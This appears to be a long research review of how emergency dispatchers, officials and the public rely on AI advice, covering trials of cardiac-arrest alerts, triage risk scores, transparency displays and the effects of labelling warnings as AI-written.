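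A 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency improved performance overall, though adding more of it didn't always help. Some studies found no improvement in accuracy, but none found a significant decline. In a 2024 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people used automated advice to manage uncrewed vehicle missions. A more detailed display improved accuracy and reduced underreliance when the advice was 65% reliable, but not when it was 90% reliable, possibly because the better system left less room for improvement.

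Operator displays might succeed where other explanations fail because reading them is already part of the job. Someone supervising three drones has to know where they are going anyway. The benefit may also come partly from operators knowing more about the situation rather than judging the machine better. Both would be useful in a control room, but only better judgement of the machine would help an operator decide whether to believe a damage map.

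### Closing the school

Short's experiments come closer to an emergency manager's work, although the participants were students. The students had to advise a school to close if at least six inches of snow would fall. Each student saw forecasts that led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time. Half the forecasts came with the data supposedly behind them: temperature, humidity, air pressure, and a map of the storm and the wind.

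In the first experiment, with 208 students, the data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. The errors reflected the ordinary difficulty of predicting weather, so nobody could have found them by studying the data. Yet when the students saw the data, they trusted the individual forecasts more and made fewer correct decisions. The data may have given them reasons to second-guess good forecasts. But the forecasts with and without data used different snowfall figures, so the data may not explain all of the decline.

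In the second experiment, with 163 students, the data matched the actual snowfall, so a student who read it perfectly could now catch every forecast error by comparing the two. The students followed the forecasts less often when they had the data, but their accuracy didn't change significantly. They weren't selective enough about which forecasts they rejected, much like Team B with its reversed damage labels.

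Short didn't tell the students how the symbols translated into inches of snow. A meteorologist, or students with an hour's training, might have caught many of the errors, so the second experiment provides little evidence of how much the same data could help people who know how to read them.

The data improved accuracy in neither experiment, but 78% of the students in one and 84% in the other preferred forecasts that came with it. More than half thought these forecasts were more accurate, though they were equally reliable. An agency that chose between the two displays by asking its staff would probably have chosen the one with the data.

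### Showing advice only when it helps

If extra information can do harm, software could withhold it in cases where it is likely to mislead. Researchers call this selective disclosure. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, work out when software should show a person the AI's advice. They define the value of information in a case *x* as

VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)

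where *r*₀ is the expected loss if the person decides without the advice and *r*₁ is the expected loss with it. If all errors count equally, these are just the chances of a wrong decision. For example, dispatchers might misjudge 30% of calls about chest pain without advice and 10% with it. The value is 0.20, so the software should show the advice. If they misjudge 10% of calls about falls without advice and 25% with it, the value is −0.15 and the software should keep quiet. When it can show advice in only a limited share of cases, the best rule is to choose those with the highest positive values.

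The values can't be observed directly, because one person can't judge the same case for the first time both with and without advice. Giacchetta and colleagues estimated them from different people's decisions on the same cases. On a set of possibly fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with it. Accuracy rose to about 81% when the learned rule chose which emails to show advice on, up to 30% of them. On a set of blurry images, advice generally helped. Accuracy was about 77% without it, 85% if everyone saw it, and 86% at best under the rule.

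They also tried the simpler rule of showing advice whenever a model was uncertain. On the emails, this never did better than showing no advice. The advice may not be good on a hard case, so a confidence score is a poor guide to when people need help.

The researchers then ran two studies with 545 new participants. The software decided when to show the advice to some participants, while the others asked for it when they wanted it. On the images, people were right 80% of the time when the software decided and 77% when they decided themselves. On the emails, there was no significant difference (82% and 83%).

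People may have resented or distrusted help they hadn't asked for. On the emails that the rule selected, they followed the advice 96% of the time when they had requested it but 85% when it appeared unrequested. Accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82% if the AI's answer had automatically replaced theirs whenever it appeared. Neither study included a group that always saw the advice, so they show how the rule compares with people's own choices but not with always showing the advice.

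A large 911 centre might have enough calls to estimate these values, but a small county would rarely have enough disasters. The method also requires deciding how bad each error is. It can give some errors more weight than others, but the experiments weighted them equally. A 911 centre that did the same might hide a correct alert about cardiac arrest because such alerts, on average, led dispatchers to misjudge more calls of other kinds.

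### Which results should carry over to trained responders?

Expertise probably matters most when it lets people judge an output for themselves. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with results from one research team that used the same experimental design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was to identify birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

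A responder could be in either position depending on the task. An experienced dispatcher listening to a caller's breathing may resemble the people looking at birds. The same dispatcher looking at a flood forecast or a satellite image of a flooded district may be closer to the people guessing at hotel reviews. Professional experience helps with a particular output only if it has taught the person something about it. The 2026 analysis loosely fits this, since online crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, but the 2024 analysis found no significant difference by type of participant.

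The findings on miscalibrated confidence should carry over fairly well to emergency responders. A paramedic might learn which roads flood from twenty years of driving an ambulance, but not that a tool is right only 70% of the time when its confidence score is 90%. Learning that takes a record of scores and outcomes, which responders rarely see. The size of the effect could differ, however. Li and colleagues expect people to decide more cautiously when the stakes are high, which might reduce overreliance on an overconfident tool and worsen underreliance on an underconfident one.

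The effect of information overload on responders is harder to predict. They have less time than people pricing apartments at home, so unfamiliar detail could distract them more. But training can teach them which line of a display to read first, as pilots learn to scan their instruments.

Research that uses disaster material doesn't settle this question. For a bachelor's thesis, *The Role of Prior AI Experience in Evaluating Human vs. LLM-Generated Rationales*, Chen (2025) had 114 people rate reasons for classifying tweets about a flood in the Philippines. Participants rated reasons from a language model as no less reliable than reasons from people. But the survey included only tweets that the model and the human labellers had classified the same way, so participants had little chance to catch the model in an error. They also didn't have to act on any of the labels.

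For responders, the most useful explanation may be a short one they can check against something they already know. If a dispatcher has heard that the bridge flooded at 7:30, the time of the satellite image is enough to tell whether it was taken before the flood. A full account of how the model interprets water and asphalt would take longer to read, and the dispatcher would have nothing to check it against.

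## What happens when responders and officials act on AI advice?

Dispatchers in Copenhagen could check an AI alert by asking the caller one more question, yet the alerts did not clearly improve their decisions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls live and estimated, every second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a set threshold, the software could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers, all nurses or paramedics, were free to ignore it.

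Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software processed 169,049 calls. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls that triggered an alert, showing the alert to the dispatcher in 2,581 and hiding it in 2,661. Most of the alerts were false alarms. The main analysis covers the 654 calls in which a national register confirmed a cardiac arrest, after other exclusions such as calls where a bystander had started CPR before calling.

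| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant (*P* = 0.15 for recognition). The trial measured decision quality and, in a further analysis, how far dispatchers followed the alerts, but it did not measure trust.

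The alerts may still have helped a little. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition runs from 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Blomberg and colleagues based the trial's size on an earlier study, in which the gap between the software and the dispatchers was ten points. But dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in this sample, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 points, even if dispatchers had followed every one.

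That 90.5% overstates how often dispatchers detect arrests, because the trial included only arrests that the software had detected, and these were evidently easier for dispatchers to detect too. Across all the calls the software processed, it detected 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers detected 77.5%.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR), the share of initial mistakes that people correct when the advice is right, was probably low. If dispatchers had missed arrests at the same rate in the 318 calls with visible alerts as in those with hidden alerts, they would have missed about 30. They missed 22, so the alerts may have corrected 8 of 30 mistakes, a RAIR of about 0.27, though the true figure could be zero. The main analysis can't measure relative self-reliance because it left out false alarms, so a dispatcher who obeyed every alert without thinking would have had a perfect score.

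If dispatchers had obeyed in this way, they would have recognised 54 more arrests across the two groups and sent 1,519 more full cardiac arrest responses, or about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest. The number of extra responses is this low partly because dispatchers already sent a full response to about two-thirds of the patients behind the false alarms. The extra responses would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. A city with spare ambulances might readily accept that increase, but in a city without them the extra responses could delay help for someone else.

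### Why did the dispatchers discount the alerts?

Only 17.8% of the alerts were correct because cardiac arrests were rare, as survivors were in the drone search. Just 1,110 of the 169,049 calls (0.66%) involved an arrest. When dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time, so they had good reason to treat an alert as weaker evidence than their own suspicion, but not to ignore it. If the software had detected as many arrests but left 99% of the other calls unflagged, instead of 97.4%, about 36% of its alerts would have been correct.

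Dispatchers also had little chance to learn which alerts to believe. Copenhagen had about 65 dispatchers, so each saw roughly 40 alerts in 16 months, of which about seven were for actual cardiac arrests. Ambulance crews had no regular way to tell dispatchers what they had found. Dispatchers could infer just as little from the absence of an alert, because the trial hid half of the alerts and overloaded servers left a quarter of all calls unprocessed. They would have seen an alert for fewer than four in ten of the arrests the software could detect.

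*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the dispatchers did not trust the software because it raised many false alarms and its alerts showed neither the words that had triggered them nor how confident the software was. This is plausible, but it comes from four online workshops of researchers and practitioners, including two people who had initiated the project, rather than from a measurement of what dispatchers thought. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given the dispatchers more training.

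Amann and colleagues argue that without explanations, the software does not really support a decision, because dispatchers can only obey it or not. They add that patients might do best if dispatchers followed it in most cases and looked out only for glaring errors. But this overlooks what dispatchers could learn from the caller. The protocol told them to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and the answer could give them evidence that the software did not yet have.

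An explanation might help a dispatcher decide what to ask. Suppose a caller says early on that her husband is "snoring", and the dispatcher takes this to mean that he is breathing. An alert that highlighted the word could prompt the dispatcher to ask what the snoring sounds like, since the gasps that sometimes follow cardiac arrest can resemble it. Amann and colleagues think this kind of highlighting is feasible, but they warn that the usual methods only approximate what a complex model does, so the highlighted word might not be what set off the alert. They want any explanation validated with dispatchers first, which is sensible because explanations in laboratory experiments often made people more likely to accept AI advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

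A confidence score would be easier to add because the software already calculated a probability every second, then reduced it to an alert or no alert. If the probabilities were accurate, showing them could have distinguished an alert that barely passed the threshold from one that was nearly certain.

Developers rarely check whether a model's probabilities match what happens to patients. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Eleven of them developed a new model, and none of the eleven made this check.

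Copenhagen put the software into routine use in autumn 2020. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study of its errors after deployment. It detected 84.5% of arrests, and 17.1% of its alerts were for real arrests, almost the same as in the trial. It often missed arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or faced a language barrier. Those calls are also hard for people, so the software may help least when dispatchers most need a second opinion. In another study of deployed software, by Byrsell and colleagues, the median time to recognition was 72 seconds for the software and 94 seconds for dispatchers. These figures measure the software's performance and don't show whether dispatchers had begun to act on it.

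### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

The only other randomised trial in the review by Lee and colleagues had a somewhat better result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied dispatch nurses at two Swedish sites when there were too few free ambulances for the patients who needed one. The patients were adults whom a nurse had judged to need a low-priority response. For a randomly chosen half of them, the nurse had AI risk scores to help decide who should get an ambulance first.

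Nurses prioritised correctly in 68.3% of cases with the scores and 62.5% without them (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). This is one of the few favourable results on decision quality from working responders. It is fragile because the interval only just excludes no effect, and Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias, compared with "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial.

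The Swedish nurses may have gained more partly because they faced a different kind of decision. In Copenhagen, an alert interrupted a dispatcher who was already forming a view of the call, and four out of five alerts were wrong. The Swedish nurses had to rank several patients anyway, often with little to separate them. A risk score only slightly better than a guess can help with that, and the nurses could use it without abandoning a firm judgement. No trial has directly compared the two kinds of advice, so this explanation is a guess.

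### Advice that matches an official's own reasoning

Emergency officials seem to prefer AI advice that matches their own way of reasoning. In *Risk Analysis*, Zhong and Xu describe a 2 × 2 experiment with 322 Chinese emergency officials that varied whether an AI recommendation matched the officials' way of reasoning and whether it expressed empathy. Matching reasoning had a strong positive effect on whether officials adopted the recommendation. Empathy had a weaker effect of its own.

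The experiment measured whether officials adopted recommendations, which is a form of reliance, but it was not designed to test whether they adopted the right ones. The effect of empathy is the more troubling of the two, because sympathetic wording about frightened residents gives officials no information about whether the dam will hold.

Whether agreement is a good reason to trust advice depends on how the agreement came about. Suppose an official and an AI tool each choose correctly between evacuating and not evacuating in 80% of floods. If their errors are independent, agreement is excellent evidence that they are right. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of floods and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree in 68% of floods and are right in 64/68, or 94%, of those.

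Now suppose that both read the same river gauge, and that in 10% of floods a faulty reading misleads them both. In the other 90%, their errors are independent. Each is still right in 80% of all floods.

| Errors of the official and the tool | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 94% |
| Partly shared (the faulty gauge) | 82% | 86% |
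| Identical | 100% | 80% |

Agreement from the tool that agrees with officials most often is the weakest evidence that they are right. Training a tool on officials' past decisions would move it towards the bottom row, because it would learn their mistakes along with their knowledge.

AI and responders also tend to agree most on easy cases, when responders have little need for a second opinion. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Shekhar and others in which GPT-4o Mini, an older language model, chose which ambulance request should come first. It agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous.

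An official who adopted advice only when it matched his own conclusion would gain nothing from it. He would be right in 80% of floods, the same as without the tool, and his RAIR would be 0. The tool can improve his decisions only when its advice differs from his conclusion and he can work out which is wrong.

But advice can match an official's reasoning and still reach a different conclusion, and the match could improve calibration if officials used it to find where they disagree with the tool. Suppose an official decides on evacuations by comparing the time until the flood arrives with the time needed to clear the roads. If a tool sets out the same comparison but includes a bridge closure she has not heard about, she has a specific fact to verify, which she would not have if the tool only gave the district a score of 0.83. An experiment could test whether this helps by including recommendations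 with well-argued mistakes and counting how many the officials caught.

Zhong and Xu offer another reason for the preference, which is that officials need a rationale they can defend if something goes wrong. That need is real, but it could lead them to favour advice that would look reasonable at an inquiry over advice that is more likely to be right, especially if nobody can easily explain the pattern behind the better advice.

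The American defence research agency DARPA set up a research programme, In the Moment, to develop medical triage algorithms that share the decision-making attributes of trusted human experts, and to examine whether people would then be more willing to delegate decisions to them. Willingness to delegate is closer to a measure of trust than of decision quality, because a medic might readily delegate to an algorithm that shares their blind spots as well as their priorities.

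### Following a chatbot through first aid

People can trust AI advice, follow it and still fail at the task. Grace, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, recruited 25 students and staff at an American university who had no first-aid training. Each entered a cubicle where a research assistant pumped fake blood from a deep shoulder wound on a mannequin. A phone rang, and ChatGPT answered as a 911 call-taker. The participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT and would have no other help.

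Trained evaluators scored the first aid from 1 to 5. Only five participants managed to cover the wound and keep firm pressure on it.

| | Controlled the bleeding (5 people) | Did not (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First-aid score (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Trust in the AI (5 to 25) | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Belief in own ability (10 to 40) | 32.0 | 32.3 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 56.7 | 58.5 |

The study measured trust and performance and found little relationship between them. That alone doesn't prove poor calibration, because both groups received mostly the same instructions and so had reason to trust the chatbot equally. They may have differed in how they carried the instructions out. It is more worrying that participants found the instructions accurate, helpful and easy to follow, even though the instructions were inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate. ChatGPT told 72% of participants to maintain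 pressure, which is essential, and 52% to reposition the body, which is often inappropriate and can cause harm.

Participants also did little to test the advice. Only 11% of their turns included a question, and no participant told the chatbot to do anything. One participant reported that the patient was unconscious and showing signs of shock, and that the bleeding was not slowing. ChatGPT soon thanked her for her cooperation and said goodbye. She scored 2 out of 5, and said afterwards that the chatbot "gave good advice", although she "would have liked more guidance".

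These participants were in the position of callers, and trained responders would probably have recognised a bad instruction about bleeding. A paramedic taking advice on an unfamiliar poison might be closer to the participants' position. The study had no group with a human call-taker, so novices might have done just as badly, and been just as trusting, with a person on the line.

The chatbot was also a general-purpose one from early 2024, and the researchers had not given it a dispatcher's script. Lee and colleagues describe a more recent simulation, by Li and others, of a system built from several language-model agents. Physicians judged its advice appropriate in 91% of simulated cases. Better advice would make this level of trust more justified, but it would not by itself help a frightened caller notice inappropriate advice any sooner.

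### Logging every recommendation

Officials who worry about blame may want a record of what the AI recommended and why. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes Climate RADAR, a system that uses language models to turn hazard data into recommendations for residents, volunteers and city staff. In interviews, city staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong, so in a pilot the system logged each recommendation with the time, the model version and the data sources. According to Lim, this increased trust among staff, whose average rating was 4.4 out of 5.

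The rating cannot support that conclusion, because Lim gives no rating from comparable staff who used the same system without the log. A user study with 52 participants did compare the whole system with a baseline. Average trust was 3.38 with the baseline and 4.41 with Climate RADAR, and the 4.4 may be the same result, rounded. But Climate RADAR differed from the baseline in much more than logging. It also gave personal recommendations instead of generic alerts and filtered the language model's output. Lim also tested the system with the risk model, the language model's safeguards or the task coordination removed, but not with the log removed.

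In the same comparison, people carried out the recommended protective action 79.4% of the time with Climate RADAR and 41.9% with the baseline, and they responded 8.6 minutes sooner on average with Climate RADAR. If the recommendations were right, people made better decisions as well as relying more on the system, which is an important gain. The figures don't show what people would do with a wrong recommendation, such as a route to a flooded shelter. A system that nearly doubles how often people act on its advice would presumably also make them more likely to follow bad advice.

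A log could improve calibration, but only if someone reads it. An emergency manager who saw that a recommendation relied on a river gauge last updated four hours earlier could ask for a fresh reading. After the flood, the agency could compare the logged recommendations with what happened and work out how often each version of the model had been right. Staff who only know that the log exists may feel safer and give the system a higher trust rating without learning when it fails.

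### Tracing a claim about overreliance

*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, appears to contain direct evidence that transparency reduces overreliance. It reports that making an AI system's decision process more transparent helped operators understand it, which reduced overreliance and led to more accurate decisions.

The source of this claim is unclear. It follows a discussion of work by Biloborodova and Skarga-Bandurova, but Domfeh and Dancy cite that work only for proposing models of trust with feedback between operators and AI agents, not for measuring overreliance. Domfeh and Dancy credit the finding to Hemmer and colleagues, but the reference number beside that name leads to a 2022 conference paper by Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh on situation awareness in AI-advised decisions. Neither the name nor the title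 identifies a study of responders in a disaster, so the claim is not good evidence about them until someone resolves the mismatch.

A closely related experiment had less favourable results. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), novices decided whether to accept trajectories suggested by an AI system that sometimes made mistakes. The test was fairly easy, because the errors were all risky ones that the researchers had designed for novices to detect. Even so, making sure that participants understood how good a suggestion was did not significantly improve their performance, or bring their picture of the situation closer to the AI's. Requiring them to interact with each source of information did bring the two pictures closer, but they found the task less pleasant.

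In their review, Domfeh and Dancy also describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues that did measure overreliance, though not among responders. When the AI was wrong, people disagreed with it 48% of the time if they had 10 seconds to decide and 67% of the time if they had 25. In Copenhagen, dispatchers who recognised a cardiac arrest did so about 20 seconds after the alert appeared. Giving a dispatcher another 15 seconds to think also leaves a patient in cardiac arrest without chest compressions for 15 more seconds.

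## How does the public respond to AI warnings and guidance in a disaster?

A resident who gets a flood warning by phone can check it only by waiting to see whether the flood comes, whereas a dispatcher who doubts an AI alert can ask the caller another question. The resident reads the warning once, may never have received one like it, and has minutes to decide whether to leave.

The outcome that matters is whether people take the right protective action. People can find a warning clear and credible and still stay at home when they should leave. Most experiments on AI-written messages measure how credible or accurate a message seems, and some ask people what they would do. The participants are members of the public, the people warnings are for, but few faced even a simulated danger.

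### What makes people act on a warning

People rarely act on a warning at once. In 2018, officials in Hawaii sent residents a false missile alert and took 38 minutes to announce the mistake. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most of the residents surveyed afterwards had looked for more information, which disaster researchers call milling, instead of seeking shelter immediately. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) adds that people also delay while they gather their immediate family and prepare to leave. An AI label could plausibly lengthen the delay by giving people one more thing to check.

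Incomplete messages also cause delay. Sutton (2025), in *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, told a US congressional subcommittee that every warning should include its source, the hazard and its impacts, the location, the time, and how people should protect themselves. Only 8.5% of the alerts that American authorities sent to mobile phones between 2012 and 2022 included all five.

Besides rewriting jargon, language models could check a draft alert for missing parts. Bittle says agencies are interested in AI for public communication because most emergency managers, like most people, aren't very good at writing alerts quickly. Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complete Message is the Best Message* that people who received a complete message in a standard format understood it better, believed it more and felt more able to act on it than people who received an alert written in the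 usual way. But agencies don't need generative AI to write complete alerts. Sutton and her team built software that takes the writer through the five parts, and trained more than 500 emergency managers to use it.

Alerts also have little room for an AI label. American phone alerts can now hold 360 characters, but many authorities still send only 90. The words "This message was generated by AI" take up 32 characters, about 9% of a long alert and more than a third of a short one, where they could displace the name of the road to take.

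### Are AI-written warnings more credible?

People may find AI-written emergency messages at least as credible as human-written ones. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* describes a University of Texas project for the city of Austin, which ran both kinds as Facebook ads in February 2025, when unexpected freezes were likely. Viewers often judged the AI-written ads more credible. The AI-written ads also made viewers more concerned, while the human-written ads made them feel safer. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, points out that people who feel safe may see no reason to prepare.

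The result is hard to interpret because Texas Connect gives no sample size and doesn't report whether viewers knew who had written each ad. If they didn't know, the study compared two sets of texts, not people's attitudes to AI. The researchers also counted clicks, comments and likes, which don't show whether anyone insulated their pipes.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) describes an experiment that separated the effect of a text from the effect of its source label. Participants rated health texts written by people and by a language model, with the source of each kind labeled sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly. The table gives their average trust scores.

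| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Written by AI | 3.92 | 3.78 |

On average, AI authorship raised trust by 0.23 points, and labelling text as AI-written lowered it by 0.13. Correctly labelled AI text therefore scored slightly higher than correctly labelled human text, though the difference of 0.11 is small compared with the scores' standard deviation of about 0.6.

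*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source. In another, learning that AI had written some advice made people think its source was less competent, but didn't change how they rated the advice or whether they intended to use it.

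All these comparisons concern how people react to the writing, so they provide little evidence about whether a warning is right. If AI writes more convincingly than a tired official, it will also do so when the evacuation route is wrong, just as a chatbot made the mistaken Hurricane Isaias graphic look professional.

### When the government and an AI system disagree

Residents may also receive warnings directly from an AI system alongside official ones. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. When both sources gave the same warning, trust and the intention to take protective action were higher still. When the warnings conflicted, participants thought more about how they might regret their choice, which contributed to a tendency to follow the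 more severe warning.

Following the more severe warning can be sensible even for someone who barely trusts its source. Suppose an unnecessary evacuation does a family one unit of harm and staying through a flood does 50. The family should leave whenever the chance of a flood is above about 2%. A fairly unreliable AI warning could easily keep their estimate above that level, even after the government has announced that there is no danger.

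People who follow the more severe of two conflicting messages are better protected against false reassurance than against false alarms. Anyone who followed this rule after seeing both the official tsunami alert and Grok's false all-clear would have stayed off the beach. But if a chatbot had falsely reported a tsunami, the same person would have gone inland unnecessarily. If that happened often, they might reasonably stop following the rule.

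When an AI system and an official forecast give the same warning, people have reason to trust it more only if the AI system does more than repeat the forecast. Two warnings based on the same source can share its errors, as when an official and an AI tool relied on the same faulty river gauge.

### What an AI label does to trust

Agencies are more likely to use AI to draft a warning that they then send in their own name. In *Building trust in AI during crises*, Cheng describes surveys of the public and of crisis communication professionals in the United States and the United Kingdom. Members of the public wanted to know when AI had helped create a message, and their trust increased when the disclosure was clear, especially if the message emphasised human oversight. Cheng gives no sample sizes or effect sizes.

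Most experiments have found that disclosing AI use reduces trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. An agency therefore can't count on gaining trust by volunteering that it used AI.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample, with 3,861 British adults chosen by probability sampling. In mid-2024, participants saw a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, it ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated the report. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy but had no detectable effect on support for it.

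Emergency managers can take some comfort from the last result, because readers' doubts about the article did not change their position on the policy. But opinions on basic income rest largely on political views that people already hold, and one article is unlikely to change them with or without a label. People rarely have a settled opinion on whether a particular creek will flood tonight, so they depend much more on the warning itself, and a small loss of credibility might have a larger effect on what they do.

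The label's effect may also have shrunk since 2024, because many more people have now used AI and some of the original reaction may have been surprise. Wang and colleagues first told half of the participants what generative AI was and that news media had begun to use it. Their estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points among these participants, compared with 0.24 among the rest.

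An experiment with real public health posts is closer to a test of official warnings. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues recruited 1,500 American adults in December 2024 and showed each four posts by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. Some saw a badge saying that AI had generated or edited the posts. Others saw a denial that AI was involved, or no mention of it. A fifth group was told only after reading all four posts that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI and decided not to disclose it. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all the posts.

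Telling people at the start lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. It also reduced learning, which is a more serious problem for an agency that needs people to remember an instruction. Long and colleagues report that people retained 17% less information, but their statistical model seems to imply a smaller effect, a 17% fall in the odds of answering a question correctly. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly on average, and a 17% fall in the odds from that level would lower their score to about 76%.

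People who learned afterwards that the CDC had used AI rated its trustworthiness half a point lower than people who had known from the start. But the late notice also revealed a decision to conceal the AI, so the lower rating may mostly reflect anger at the concealment. It is less clear whether early disclosure harmed trust in the CDC. Long and colleagues report a significant drop after disclosure in their results, but write in their discussion that early disclosure had no effect on the source's credibility.

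The surveys and the experiments may be compatible, because people can sincerely want to know whether AI was used and still think less of a message once they do. They may also overestimate how much AI was used. Long and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi in which people assumed that "AI-generated" meant complete automation. The penalty disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had only helped with the draft or made it clearer, which fits Cheng's finding on human oversight. But labeling the CDC posts "edited by AI" did as much damage as labeling them "generated by AI".

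### Do labels help people reject false messages?

In the basic income and CDC experiments, everyone saw the same content with or without a label, so a fall in credibility was not evidence that people were judging it better. *Visible sources and invisible risks*, by Lin and Zhang, also tested false messages. Between March and May 2024, 433 people in China each rated eight posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 had written all eight, four of them accurate and four based on known rumours. The researchers randomly gave some posts a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

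The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. Participants with more negative attitudes to AI lowered their ratings of accurate posts more, but those attitudes did not reliably make the notice reduce belief in false posts on either topic.

Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, but also with a lack of human expertise, which makes an accurate explanation less believable. A simpler possibility is that the notice made readers less sure of their first impressions. The researchers had used a pretest to choose accurate posts that people rated above 3.5 and false ones rated between 1.5 and 2.5, and less certain readers would move both ratings towards the middle. The study used only four false posts, and Lin and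 Zhang acknowledge that most earlier research found a uniformly negative effect, so it is too early to expect labels to make people believe hoaxes in general.

Even a uniformly negative effect can make decisions worse. Suppose that a share *b* of the messages people receive in a disaster are true. People follow a share *h* of the true messages and a share *f* of the false ones. The share of messages to which they respond correctly is

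*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*)

If a label lowers both *h* and *f* by the same amount *d*, this share changes by

−*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *d* = (1 − 2*b*) × *d*

which is negative whenever more than half of the messages are true. The next table applies this to 100 messages, 90 true and 10 false, under four invented patterns of response.

| Effect of the label | True messages followed | False messages followed | Correct responses |
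|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 78 |
| Doubt every message more | 63 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 70 |
| Doubt true ones more and false ones less | 63 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 68 |
| Doubt only false ones more | 72 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 81 |

People in the second row trust AI less but are no better at telling true warnings from false ones. They reject one more false message and nine more true ones. The same general doubt would help if most messages were rumours, so a label could be useful on viral videos but harmful on official alerts.

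The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious. If ignoring a true warning is nine times as bad as following a false one, general doubt does harm whenever more than a tenth of the messages are true.

Labels can also change how people see messages that don't carry one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research on the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the others seem more credible, even if the researchers explain the labelling policy. A study cited in *Unspectacular Feed* found that labelling AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims that came with them. But it also made people more receptive to false claims with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled images.

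This is a particular problem in disasters, because an honest agency will label its AI-written alert and a hoaxer will not. Beaty describes a related danger that legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". Once people know that fakes exist, they dismiss inconvenient real evidence more readily and may hesitate when a genuine warning arrives. Beaty adds that engagement with a viral post can have a median half-life of under two hours, so corrections often come after most of its audience has seen it.

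### Telling people that a message may be wrong

*Unspectacular Feed* distinguishes process labels, which describe how content was made, from harm labels, which indicate that it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but harm labels, alone or combined with process labels, were better suited to discouraging people from sharing them. However, someone has to assess a message before it can carry a harm label, and during a flood there may be nobody free to do that.

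Automated fact-checkers could respond faster than human ones. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which a total of 1,372 people read a false claim about gun ownership and crime, then a correction attributed to an AI fact-checker. When the researchers described the fact-checker as 67% accurate, people held on to the claim more if it suited their existing beliefs. When they described it as 97% accurate, existing beliefs had less influence.

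In this study, a statement about the fact-checker's track record helped people accept an accurate correction. The study did not test what happens when the fact-checker is wrong, for instance when it marks a real evacuation order as a hoax.

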